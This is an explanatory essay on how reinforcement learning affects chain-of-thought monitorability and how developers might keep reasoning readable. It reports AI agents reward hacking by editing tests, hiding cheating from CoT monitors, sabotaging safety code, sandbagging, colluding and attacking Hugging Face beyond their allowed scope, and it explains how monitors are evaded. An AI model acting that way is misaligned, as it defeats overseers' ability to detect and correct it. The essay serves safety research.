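Some rewards on the CoT lead to concealment, but grading each step of a solution for correctness doesn't appear to, and neither does DeepSeek-R1's reward for keeping to one language. In 2026, Max Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an explanation for the difference.

They divide the total reward into one part that depends only on the CoT's text and another that depends only on the output. The CoT reward determines which words the model should write, while the output reward determines which computation it has to do, because only some computations lead to a good result. They assume that models start out transparent, writing down the important steps of hard problems in ordinary language, and ask whether a model can keep doing this and still earn both rewards.

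- The rewards conflict if text that scores well on the CoT reward can't describe the computation that the output reward requires.
- They are independent, or "orthogonal", if at least some text can score well and also describe that computation accurately.
- They are aligned if writing text that scores well makes the model do computations that improve its output.

The rewards in OpenAI's experiment conflict, because the agent had to cheat to pass the hard tests but keep any sign of cheating out of its CoT to satisfy the monitor. A reward for writing the CoT in capital letters would be independent of the reward for passing the tests, since the agent could still write, in capitals, that it is going to hack them. A reward for correct reasoning steps is aligned with a reward for correct answers.

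This also settles a disagreement about process supervision. Researchers had long considered it safer than outcome reward because it teaches a model to reach the right answer for the right reasons. But Baker and colleagues found that one form of it, adding a CoT monitor to the reward, made their agent's reasoning less informative. Both can be true because a grader that checks arithmetic rarely conflicts with the output reward, while one that looks for bad intentions conflicts with it whenever acting on those intentions increases that reward.

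Kaufmann and colleagues tested the account by training models with different pairs of rewards. In one task, a model inserted a backdoor (a hidden weakness) into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model tracked a series of coin flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin's state. Before training, they classified each pair by whether its rewards conflicted. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting pairs and stayed high under the others.

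The classification of a length penalty depends on the task. In the coin task, a strict penalty left no room for clear reasoning, and the model used abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with certainty. The same penalty would cause no conflict on a problem that needs only two short sentences.

The researchers also found that models learned conflicting pairs much more slowly than the others, because the models had a strong tendency to write down what they were doing. This could explain why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation even though the reward favoured it, and it fits the differences between the cases above:

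| Case | Do the rewards conflict? | Pressure on the CoT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding agent | Yes, when cheating is easier than solving the task | Strong, on every attempt | Monitor catches almost no cheating by the end |
| Google's small run | Probably, when a hack is available | Not stated, in a small run | Silent share of hacks rises from 11.2% to 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Perhaps, in rare attempts | Too weak to detect, on 1.5% of attempts | No measurable change |
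| Penalty on mentioning a hint in the output | Yes, once the penalty spills over | Indirect | CoT mentions the hint much less often |

This account is hard to apply in practice. To classify a pair of rewards, a developer has to know which computations will earn a high output reward, and reward hacks are by definition the ones the developer didn't foresee. A monitor that penalises talk of cheating is harmless in an environment where cheating is impossible. But if the agent finds a loophole halfway through training, as OpenAI's did twice, the same monitor starts to reward the agent for not mentioning it, just when the developer most needs the agent to disclose it.

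## Does reinforcement learning add dangers that readable reasoning does not offset?

The coding agents that learned to hide their cheating had first learned to cheat because their reward checked only whether the tests passed. So even RL that doesn't reward or penalise the CoT can teach behaviour that developers don't want. The case for training on reasoning can still hold, as long as readable reasoning lets overseers catch more misbehaviour than RL adds.

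### What a reward for success teaches

A model that learns from text imitates what the writers did. If one programmer in a thousand gets past a failing test by editing the test, a perfect imitator does so about once in a thousand attempts, whether or not the edit works. RL makes successful attempts more likely, so if editing the test works, the model learns to do it more often.

Suppose RL includes the usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Let $p_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the reference copy gives to a whole attempt $\tau$, $R(\tau)$ the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is

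$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{p_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{\sum_{\tau'} p_0(\tau')\,e^{R(\tau')/\beta}}$$

With rewards of 0 and 1 and an invented $\beta$ of 0.1, each successful attempt becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to each failed one. Take an agent that cheats in 0.1% of its attempts before RL, and suppose that cheating always works:

| Honest attempts that succeed before RL | Attempts that cheat at the optimum |
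|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9% |
| None | 96% |

At the optimum, the reward raises the probability of honest and dishonest successes by the same factor, so most successes come from cheating on tasks where honest work almost never succeeds. Real training stops short of this optimum, but developers have a reason to train on hard tasks, since the model learns nothing from a task it always solves. They also can't always tell a very hard task from an impossible one.

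Outcome reward favours persistence for a similar reason. If an agent has a 2% chance of passing on each try, by any means, ten tries give it an 18% chance of a reward and 100 tries give it 87%, while admitting that it is stuck gets no reward. A human programmer would often stop and ask whether the task is possible, and a model trained on human text will tend to do the same. Developers can reward an agent for stopping, but only if they know when it should have stopped.

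Reinforcement learning also rewards planning. An agent may spend its first 20 steps finding out how its work will be graded. If that leads to a pass, training reinforces all of those steps, which is the kind of learning Brandes worried about.

Models trained only to imitate text can also learn to cheat, persist and plan, because people do these things and write about them. But next-token prediction doesn't push a model to do them more often than its training text suggests. That protection weakens once developers add transcripts from RL-trained agents to the text.

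Pachocki says a model may start out with generally aligned thoughts and then, under enough training on very hard objectives, learn to bend them to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. Such a CoT would be readable, but a monitor looking for an open statement of bad intent could miss the problem.

### How reward hacking spreads

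An agent that edits tests is a much larger problem if learning to do so also changes how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic tested whether this happens in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model knowledge of some reward hacks, either by adding invented documents to its training data or through the prompt. They then trained it by RL on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs, chosen because the hacks worked there.

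The model learned to reward-hack, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave on unrelated tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned. They also had it work on the code of a safety research project, including a tool for detecting reward hacks. Although nobody had trained it to, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time and built detectors that were on average only 65% as effective as a normal model's.

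Anthropic's explanation is that the model had learned from pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so reinforcing the cheating strengthened the rest. The best evidence for this comes from inoculation prompting, in which the researchers added a line to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but misalignment on other tests fell by 75–90%. The misalignment had apparently spread because the model treated the cheating as forbidden.

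Preventing the hacks also worked, as did more varied RLHF safety training. After ordinary RLHF on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, so a developer who tests mainly by chatting could miss the misalignment.

Readable reasoning would have helped an overseer here, because in 40–80% of the misaligned responses the reasoning was misaligned but the final answer looked fine. In one, the model reasoned that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. But this help isn't guaranteed. In a repeat of the experiment, open models trained with a penalty for drifting wrote innocent CoTs while they hacked.

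The study shows what can happen once a model learns to hack, but it doesn't show how often models learn to hack in ordinary training. The researchers supplied the hacks and chose environments where those hacks worked. However, OpenAI's coding agent found two such hacks without help.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

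Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden code by using one specified flaw in a program. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the target programs. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

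Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how they would be graded. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, but they had already worked out how to produce the codes. They believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained in the wrong way. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes.

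Much of this fits what outcome reward should teach. The tasks were impossible, the agents kept going for days, and they thought constantly about how they would be scored. But to get information for the others, some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances. A model that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that. One researcher suggested that OpenAI's training of agents to collaborate in certain cases might explain this behavior.

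The inquiry did not cover how training produced this behaviour. METR had proposed that such investigations also examine whether particular RL runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, The Decoder reported. OpenAI traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the attack, and called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to the news site CyberScoop. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. RL could therefore have reinforced the habit whenever the boards helped an agent pass, though no public evidence shows that it did.

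The explanation of the agents' motive depends heavily on their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw CoT, as well as the messages. They used AI agents to classify motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The analysis found an interest in the grader in 97 of these transcripts and rated it the main motive in about 60. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

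The agents were often frank in their reasoning. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The CoT was also better evidence than the record of actions in one respect. Agents falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, as small tests of ways to fool the grader, but they showed little interest in manipulating their CoT.

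Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

The CoT explained the attack afterwards but did not stop it. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage that led to a security investigation. OpenAI approved a restart of the experiments on 7 July, and the attack began within days. No agent alerted a human. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes more oversight through CoT monitoring, which would let staff use the CoT while they can still act on it.

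### Misalignment without reasoning RL

Models that never had this training can also deceive. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. Apollo put six models in situations where scheming would help them reach a goal. OpenAI's o1 was the only one sold as a reasoning model, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B also schemed in at least one test.

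In one test, the model found a document saying that developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% of the sums right in this test, compared with 99% otherwise. However, the reasoning model, o1, stood out for how consistently it kept up a deception, doing so in more than 85% of follow-up questions.

Misalignment can also spread from a narrow habit without RL. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, much as it did under Anthropic's inoculation prompts.

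So the spread comes from learning to do something the model recognises as wrong, and both fine-tuning on a dataset and outcome RL can teach that. Betley and colleagues put the bad examples in a dataset, which a careful developer could have inspected before training. In outcome RL, the model produces its own bad examples during training, and the reward reinforces the ones that work.

### Fewer flags and a less informative CoT

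RL can also remove misaligned habits. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training, and attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading in RL. Its broadest comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol used 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Both models continued the same tasks with simulated tools, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system.

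Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But OpenAI judged misalignment from the CoT, and Astra's CoT is less informative. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. Such a large drop in detection is hard to believe for something like deleting a user's data, since the action itself would reveal the misbehaviour, but easier to believe for deliberately poor work.

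Astra also wrote that it might be in a test more often than Sol did, in 9.6% of the tasks compared with 2.8%. Excluding every task where either model wrote this slightly widened the gap in serious flags, to 57%. This check misses any task where a model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

Other tests don't all point the same way:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on an off-limits system during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
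| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work, with the default instructions to ask first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| False data labels in Apollo Research's welfare study | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed attacks on out-of-scope software projects, in UK AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The test in the first row most closely resembles the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI built that test after the incident and says it did not train on copies of it. Sol is a weak baseline here because it took part in the attack. Apollo Research considers the low rates it measured weak evidence, because Astra so often mentioned being tested.

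Financial Express, the source of the figures in the last row, also reports that the attacks became much rarer when the instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. The row counts completed attacks, so it measures skill as well as willingness, since a weaker model could try just as often and fail.

Lower monitorability matters most when misbehaviour looks like honest failure. According to Transformer, OpenAI concedes that it would probably not notice if Astra covertly underperformed, and Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, says he is very worried that this is already happening on safety tasks. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research in its tests.

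The improvement may not last either. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model proved more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI plans to do more RL on it.

### Equal capability or actual capability

Whether RL's dangers outweigh its readability depends on what one compares it with. Start with two systems of equal capability, one prompted and one trained by RL. Let $m$ be the share of tasks on which a system misbehaves and $d$ the share of that misbehaviour that overseers catch. The undetected part is $m(1-d)$, so the RL-trained system is safer when

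$$\frac{m_{\text{RL}}}{m_{\text{prompt}}} < \frac{1-d_{\text{prompt}}}{1-d_{\text{RL}}}$$

Suppose overseers catch 40% of the prompted system's misbehaviour and 80% of the other's. RL can then triple the rate of misbehaviour before it loses the advantage. If Astra-like changes reduce the 80% to 60%, it can only add half. (These numbers are invented.)

The prompted system would bring some of the same dangers. To match an RL-trained agent on long tasks, it would need a scaffold that plans and retries. Retrying until a check passes selects for cheating, as a reward does. If a model cheats in 0.1% of attempts at an impossible task, a scaffold that allows 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of accepting a cheat. But retrying doesn't change the model, so the cheating can't spread to its other behaviour as it did in Anthropic's study.

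So RL could still be the better choice at equal capability, particularly if developers prevent hacking or use inoculation prompts. Nobody appears to have measured $m$ and $d$ for a prompted system and an RL-trained one with matching scores, so this judgement is based more on reasoning about mechanisms than on direct evidence.

Comparing the two routes at the capability each reaches in practice adds two factors to the formula, the number of tasks people delegate and the harm each failure can do. RL raises both because it makes models more reliable on long tasks, which helps with break-ins as well as software projects. The models that schemed in Apollo Research's 2024 tests did so over a few steps in a staged setting, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together for days against real systems.

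Suppose RL leads people to hand over ten times as many tasks, with the same harm per failure. The rate of undetected failures would have to fall by a factor of ten to keep total harm constant. Astra's halving of serious flags, even taken at face value, falls well short of that. On this comparison the premise fails, and readable reasoning does not offset the harm RL adds. Anyone who thinks a weaker prompted system is a real option, as Brandes does, should give this comparison more weight than the equal-capability case. Those who expect developers to reach the same capability anyway will see the added harm as a result of progress that prompting would not avoid.

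## Can developers train for reasoning and keep it readable?

Developers have options besides prompting a model and training it with an unrestricted reward. They can change what graders see, which tokens each reward affects, how large the model is, and how much it can compute before each token. Each of these options reduces capability, costs money or slows things down.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

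The simplest safeguard is to remove the CoT from the record that the grader scores. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that if nothing in the CoT can lower the reward, the model learns to treat it as private, and training puts less pressure on the model to leave things out.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that developers should hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders and adjust the graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments.

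Training a model to reason while keeping its reasoning readable is hard. In OpenAI's coding experiment, a monitor caught 60% of instances of the two main hacks from actions and outputs alone, and 95% when it could also read the CoT. If graders caught hacks at the same rates, hiding the CoT from them would let 35 more hacks in every 100 earn a reward. Developers accept this to avoid teaching the model to hack without revealing it in the CoT.

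Developers can still use the CoT outside the reward. The guidelines recommend live monitoring that alerts someone on call and automatically pauses a run before it causes harm. A pause doesn't update the model's weights, so it puts no direct pressure on the CoT. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

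Google says it follows a similar rule, and Anthropic called its own CoT exposure an error, which suggests that it meant to do the same. OpenAI has made this mistake too, so such a rule needs automatic checks. DeepSeek-AI, by contrast, chose to let a safety grader read R1's reasoning. The review *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* calls today's mostly readable reasoning a "happy accident".

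Korbak and colleagues do not want an absolute rule against grading the reasoning, because they think some grading might make models much better aligned, which could justify a small loss of monitorability. They also decline to recommend showing the CoT to users. Users could report problems, but the developer would then have a commercial reason to train the CoT to look harmless.

### Separating the reasoner from the writer

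A penalty on the output can also change the CoT, even when graders can't see the CoT. This effect is called spillover, and Drori and colleagues tested two remedies for it in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*.

The first, "mind & face", uses one model to write the CoT and another to read it and write the output. Daniel Kokotajlo originally proposed the idea as "Shoggoth + Face", and the commenter who defended training on reasoning wanted a similar separation. Using two models removes only the pressure that comes through shared weights. In experiments for an earlier research note, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, it did not fully prevent spillover.

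Reward targeting removes the remaining pressure by leaving the penalty out of the update to the CoT. Let $\theta$ be the reasoner's weights and $\phi$ the writer's, with $T$ the reward for the task and $P$ the penalty. When a developer combines both remedies, the updates follow

$$\text{reasoner: } \mathbb{E}\big[\,T(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c|x)\,\big], \qquad \text{writer: } \mathbb{E}\big[\,(T(y)-P(y))\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(y|x,c)\,\big]$$

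The invented model described earlier loses a point if its output mentions the file where it found the answer. The penalty cut its average reward to 0.60 after an open CoT, compared with 0.95 after a silent one. With reward targeting, the CoT is rewarded only on $T$, which is 1 in both cases, so training favours neither CoT. The writer still loses a point whenever it mentions the file, so it learns not to mention it.

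Drori and colleagues averaged their results over 10 runs:

| Task | Output penalty alone | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting an answer stored in a script | CoT mentions the script less often | No spillover, and training reward stays high |
| Factoring a derivative | Expanded derivative disappears from the CoT | Most of it returns, with the same training reward |
| Answering a question from a hint | CoT mentions the hint much less often | CoT stays as open as without a penalty, but training reward falls close to zero |

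The Pareto improvement claimed in the abstract, meaning a gain in one respect with no loss in another, holds for the first two tasks but not the third, where each remedy reduced the reward even when used alone. One plausible reason is that a CoT that discusses the hint makes the writer likely to repeat it, and the writer has to learn to leave it out without any help from changes to the CoT. A similar problem arises whenever a commercial model needs to think about something it shouldn't tell the user.

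Separate models also take more computation to run. The writer has different weights, so it can't reuse the reasoner's stored internal results and has to process the whole CoT itself. Nearly every token goes through both networks, which roughly doubles the computation if the models are the same size. The response time increases by less than that because a transformer can process existing text in parallel.

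### Paying for a smaller model that reasons longer

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it out. To measure this effect, Guan and colleagues trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. They trained each model with RL on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and tested it at several levels of reasoning effort. They then compared the monitorability of models with equal average scores on three capability benchmarks.

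In general, a smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. All the models had received RL, so the experiment doesn't compare RL with prompting. It does support the commenter's view that, at equal capability, a system with a weaker forward pass and a longer CoT is easier to oversee.

A developer can estimate the extra computation, because a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes. The table does this for three options, with invented values for everything else:

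| | Large model, brief reasoning | Large model, longer reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 200 billion | 50 billion |
| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Operations per answer | 400 trillion | 1,200 trillion | 1,200 trillion |
| Tokens per second | 80 | 80 | 200 |
| Waiting time | 12.5 seconds | 37.5 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Benchmark score | 72% | 76% | 73% |
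| Monitorability (g-mean²) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Using the small model instead of the large model with brief reasoning triples the computation and leaves the score about the same. With that much computation, the large model could have reasoned for longer and scored three points higher on the benchmark. OpenAI calls this kind of sacrifice a monitorability tax.

A developer can limit the extra computing cost by using the small model only for requests where mistakes would be most dangerous, but must identify those requests in advance. If they make up 5% of requests and each costs three times as much to run, the total computing bill rises by 10%.

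The evidence for this option has gaps. Guan and colleagues trained each model size only once, and the medium-sized model's monitorability was far off the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. Guan and colleagues did not consider waiting time.

Asking follow-up questions takes less compute, because the developer can do it only for cases worth a closer look. After the model answers, the developer continues the conversation with a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and a monitor reads the new CoT. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had originally reasoned little. It helped less when the monitor saw only the follow-up answer, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their answers. OpenAI considers these results preliminary.

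### Rewarding the CoT for being informative

All the measures so far try to protect or lengthen the CoT. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar instead reward the model when its CoT carries information about the output. They use mutual information, which here measures how much reading the CoT reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ pairs of a CoT $c_i$ and an output $y_i$. The training program then calculates how likely the model would have been to write each output after each of the $n$ CoTs. The reward for pair $i$ is

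$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\log p(y_i|x,c_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(y_i|x,c_k)\right)\right]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the output. The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own CoT than after the average CoT for the same prompt.

Suppose a coding agent makes four attempts at a task and edits a test in one of them. Treat the edit as a single token and use invented probabilities:

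| | After its own CoT | After the other three | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT announces the edit | 0.80 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25 | log(0.80/0.25) ≈ 1.16 |
| CoT is vague | 0.30 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.25 | log(0.30/0.25) ≈ 0.18 |

Training favours CoT in which the model states that it is editing the tests, and the program has no rule that counts such edits as cheating. Training also doesn't use a monitor, so the model can't learn to evade one.

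Two additions keep the reward from going wrong. A model could raise its average by making its clearest CoTs even clearer, so Bakker and Anwar maximise the average of the lowest 75% of rewards, written LCVaR. A model could also invent a private code, for instance by writing "the weather is fine" whenever it is about to edit a test. To discourage this, they limit how far the model's choice of output after a given CoT can move from that of the starting model:

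$$\max_\theta\; \text{LCVaR}_{0.75}(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\chi^2}\big(p_\theta(y|x,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(y|x,c)\big) \le \epsilon$$

$D_{\chi^2}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $\epsilon$ is the amount of change allowed. The starting model would rarely edit a test after a remark about the weather, so using the code would count as a large change. The information reward updates only the CoT tokens and the limit updates only the output tokens, a separation also used in reward targeting.

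### Three damaged models

Bakker and Anwar tested this on models whose CoTs had become less informative in three ways. For the first, they had trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to shorten its reasoning. Another model graded its CoTs from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. Shortening had reduced the score on GPQA-Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, which the model hadn't trained on, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

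The second was a small Qwen model that had learned to pass visible tests with faulty code while hiding this from a CoT monitor. In the third case, GPT-OSS-120B played a customer-support agent. Researchers had trained it on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects and warned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Multiplying each rate of misbehaviour by the share the monitor missed gives the last column:

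| Model | Misbehaves | Monitor catches | Misbehaves undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | about 85% |
| Coding model, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | about 17% |
| Support agent, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | about 34% |
| Support agent, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | about 2% |

The coding model also wrote correct programs 48.6% of the time, up from 11.2%, though the training did not reward correct code. Bakker and Anwar found that this was mostly because the model had returned to kinds of reasoning it could already turn into correct code, not because it had learned to write better code from the same reasoning. They call this shift "replacement", in contrast to "revelation", where the model keeps the behaviour and starts to disclose it.

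Without the limit on output changes, the support agent completely stopped denying defects. The coding model cheated less than with the limit, but it wrote correct code only 20.7% of the time. The monitor also wrongly flagged 20.1% of its attempts that weren't hacks, compared with 3.9%.

The method also helped undamaged models. On three safety benchmarks, monitors predicted more accurately from part of a CoT whether the response would be unsafe. On HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%.

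### New distortions

A model can exploit any reward on its CoT. The reward for information seems less dangerous than a penalty for suspicious remarks, because a model can usually earn the reward while being open about what it is doing. But the formula leaves other gaps.

It provides no signal about habits that never vary. If the loan officer approves every Canadian, "approve" is almost certain after every CoT for a Canadian applicant, so the reward for that decision is about zero whether or not the CoT mentions nationality. This matters because models most easily absorb simple habits like this into the forward pass.

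A CoT can also predict a decision without explaining it. "I will reject this application" makes the rejection nearly certain, so it can earn as much reward as a full account of the reasons. Such a CoT helps a monitor stop a bad action, but it doesn't show a researcher why the model chose that action.

In principle, a model could also get a higher reward by varying its decisions. If it picked approval or rejection at random in its CoT and then followed that choice, the CoT would be highly informative about the decision. The limit on outputs wouldn't prevent this because it applies only after the CoT is fixed. Bakker and Anwar saw no such harm to accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME, where scores held steady or improved after training on the shortened model, but their objective has no term that rewards correct answers.

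The CoTs did get longer. On a test of ethical judgments with a cue that favoured one answer, the average CoT grew from about 35 sentences to 78. The share of CoTs with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 24% to 32%, which is within the margin of error. Most of the extra text therefore made no clear difference to the answer.

Reassuringly, Bakker and Anwar found no meaningful rise in CoT controllability on GPQA once they accounted for length. They have not yet tested whether the gains survive further training or renewed pressure from a monitor, or whether the method works on problems that arise naturally in stronger agents. Until someone does, the method makes more sense as a final repair stage, with separate checks for concealment, than as a reason to relax the rule against grading CoTs.

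### Limiting what happens before each token

A developer can also restrict silent computation directly. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and colleagues propose training a model to end its forward pass early on tokens that are easy to predict. They expect the model to write out more of its reasoning as a result. A 60-layer model that used 30 layers per token on average and wrote twice as many tokens would run the same number of layers in total. But hard tokens would still get all 60 layers, and the most important silent reasoning probably happens on those tokens.

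A cap on serial depth would apply to every token, including in looped models. Its main advantage is that engineers could calculate a model's depth from its design before paying to train it. Monitorability tests, by contrast, require a trained model, which may detect that it is being tested.

However, depth is a crude proxy. If Pachocki's statement about GPT-6 Astra is right, a cap at twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed the model despite its large jump in no-CoT capability.

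Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity would cover gains from better pretraining, which a depth cap misses. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes his list of the measure's weaknesses, including that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. That is a serious gap in a general limit on capability, but it is partly an advantage for keeping reasoning readable, because developers who had reached the limit could still improve their models by training them to reason in text. A perplexity limit would thus push companies towards the choice the commenter hoped they would make on their own. It would also need a cap on depth, since companies could otherwise add loops rather than train models to reason in text.

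### Publishing the results and agreeing on limits

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) and use the results when making decisions. For example, a developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability fell during training.

OpenAI has adopted part of this. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI began reporting CoT controllability in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which controlled its CoT successfully 0.3% of the time when the CoT was 10,000 characters long. Outsiders learned about Astra's much higher score six months later because OpenAI reported the measure regularly. But OpenAI still released Astra, so disclosure alone doesn't set a minimum standard. A useful report would include the no-CoT time horizon, controllability and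 monitorability at equal CoT lengths, and how much training exposed the CoT to graders.

A company that holds back on its own takes a commercial risk. Suppose computing takes up 40 cents of every dollar it charges. Switching all its customers to the small model in the earlier example would raise that to $1.20, and rivals that kept the large model could undercut it. If every developer had to make the same change, they could all raise prices without any of them losing its competitive position. Countries face the same problem. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), which proposes a starting point for shared safety standards, acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

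Companies sometimes accept such disadvantages alone. OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But each company can decide for itself when to stop accepting them, and each knows its rivals may not wait.

Common limits of the kind Pachocki proposes would address this problem. He thinks AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, which would leave little time to negotiate the limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks perplexity is a good candidate to be one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who thinks it is a much better measure than computing power alone, since more efficient training gets more capability from the same hardware.

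Developers would still have to agree on how to measure it. They train on different mixtures of data, so a test text that resembles one company's data would make its models look stronger. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, small improvements in score will mean larger gains in intelligence. A limit set at a round number could therefore be much looser than intended. An outside body could hold the test text and examine each model's architecture, but companies would have to give it access to some of their most valuable secrets.
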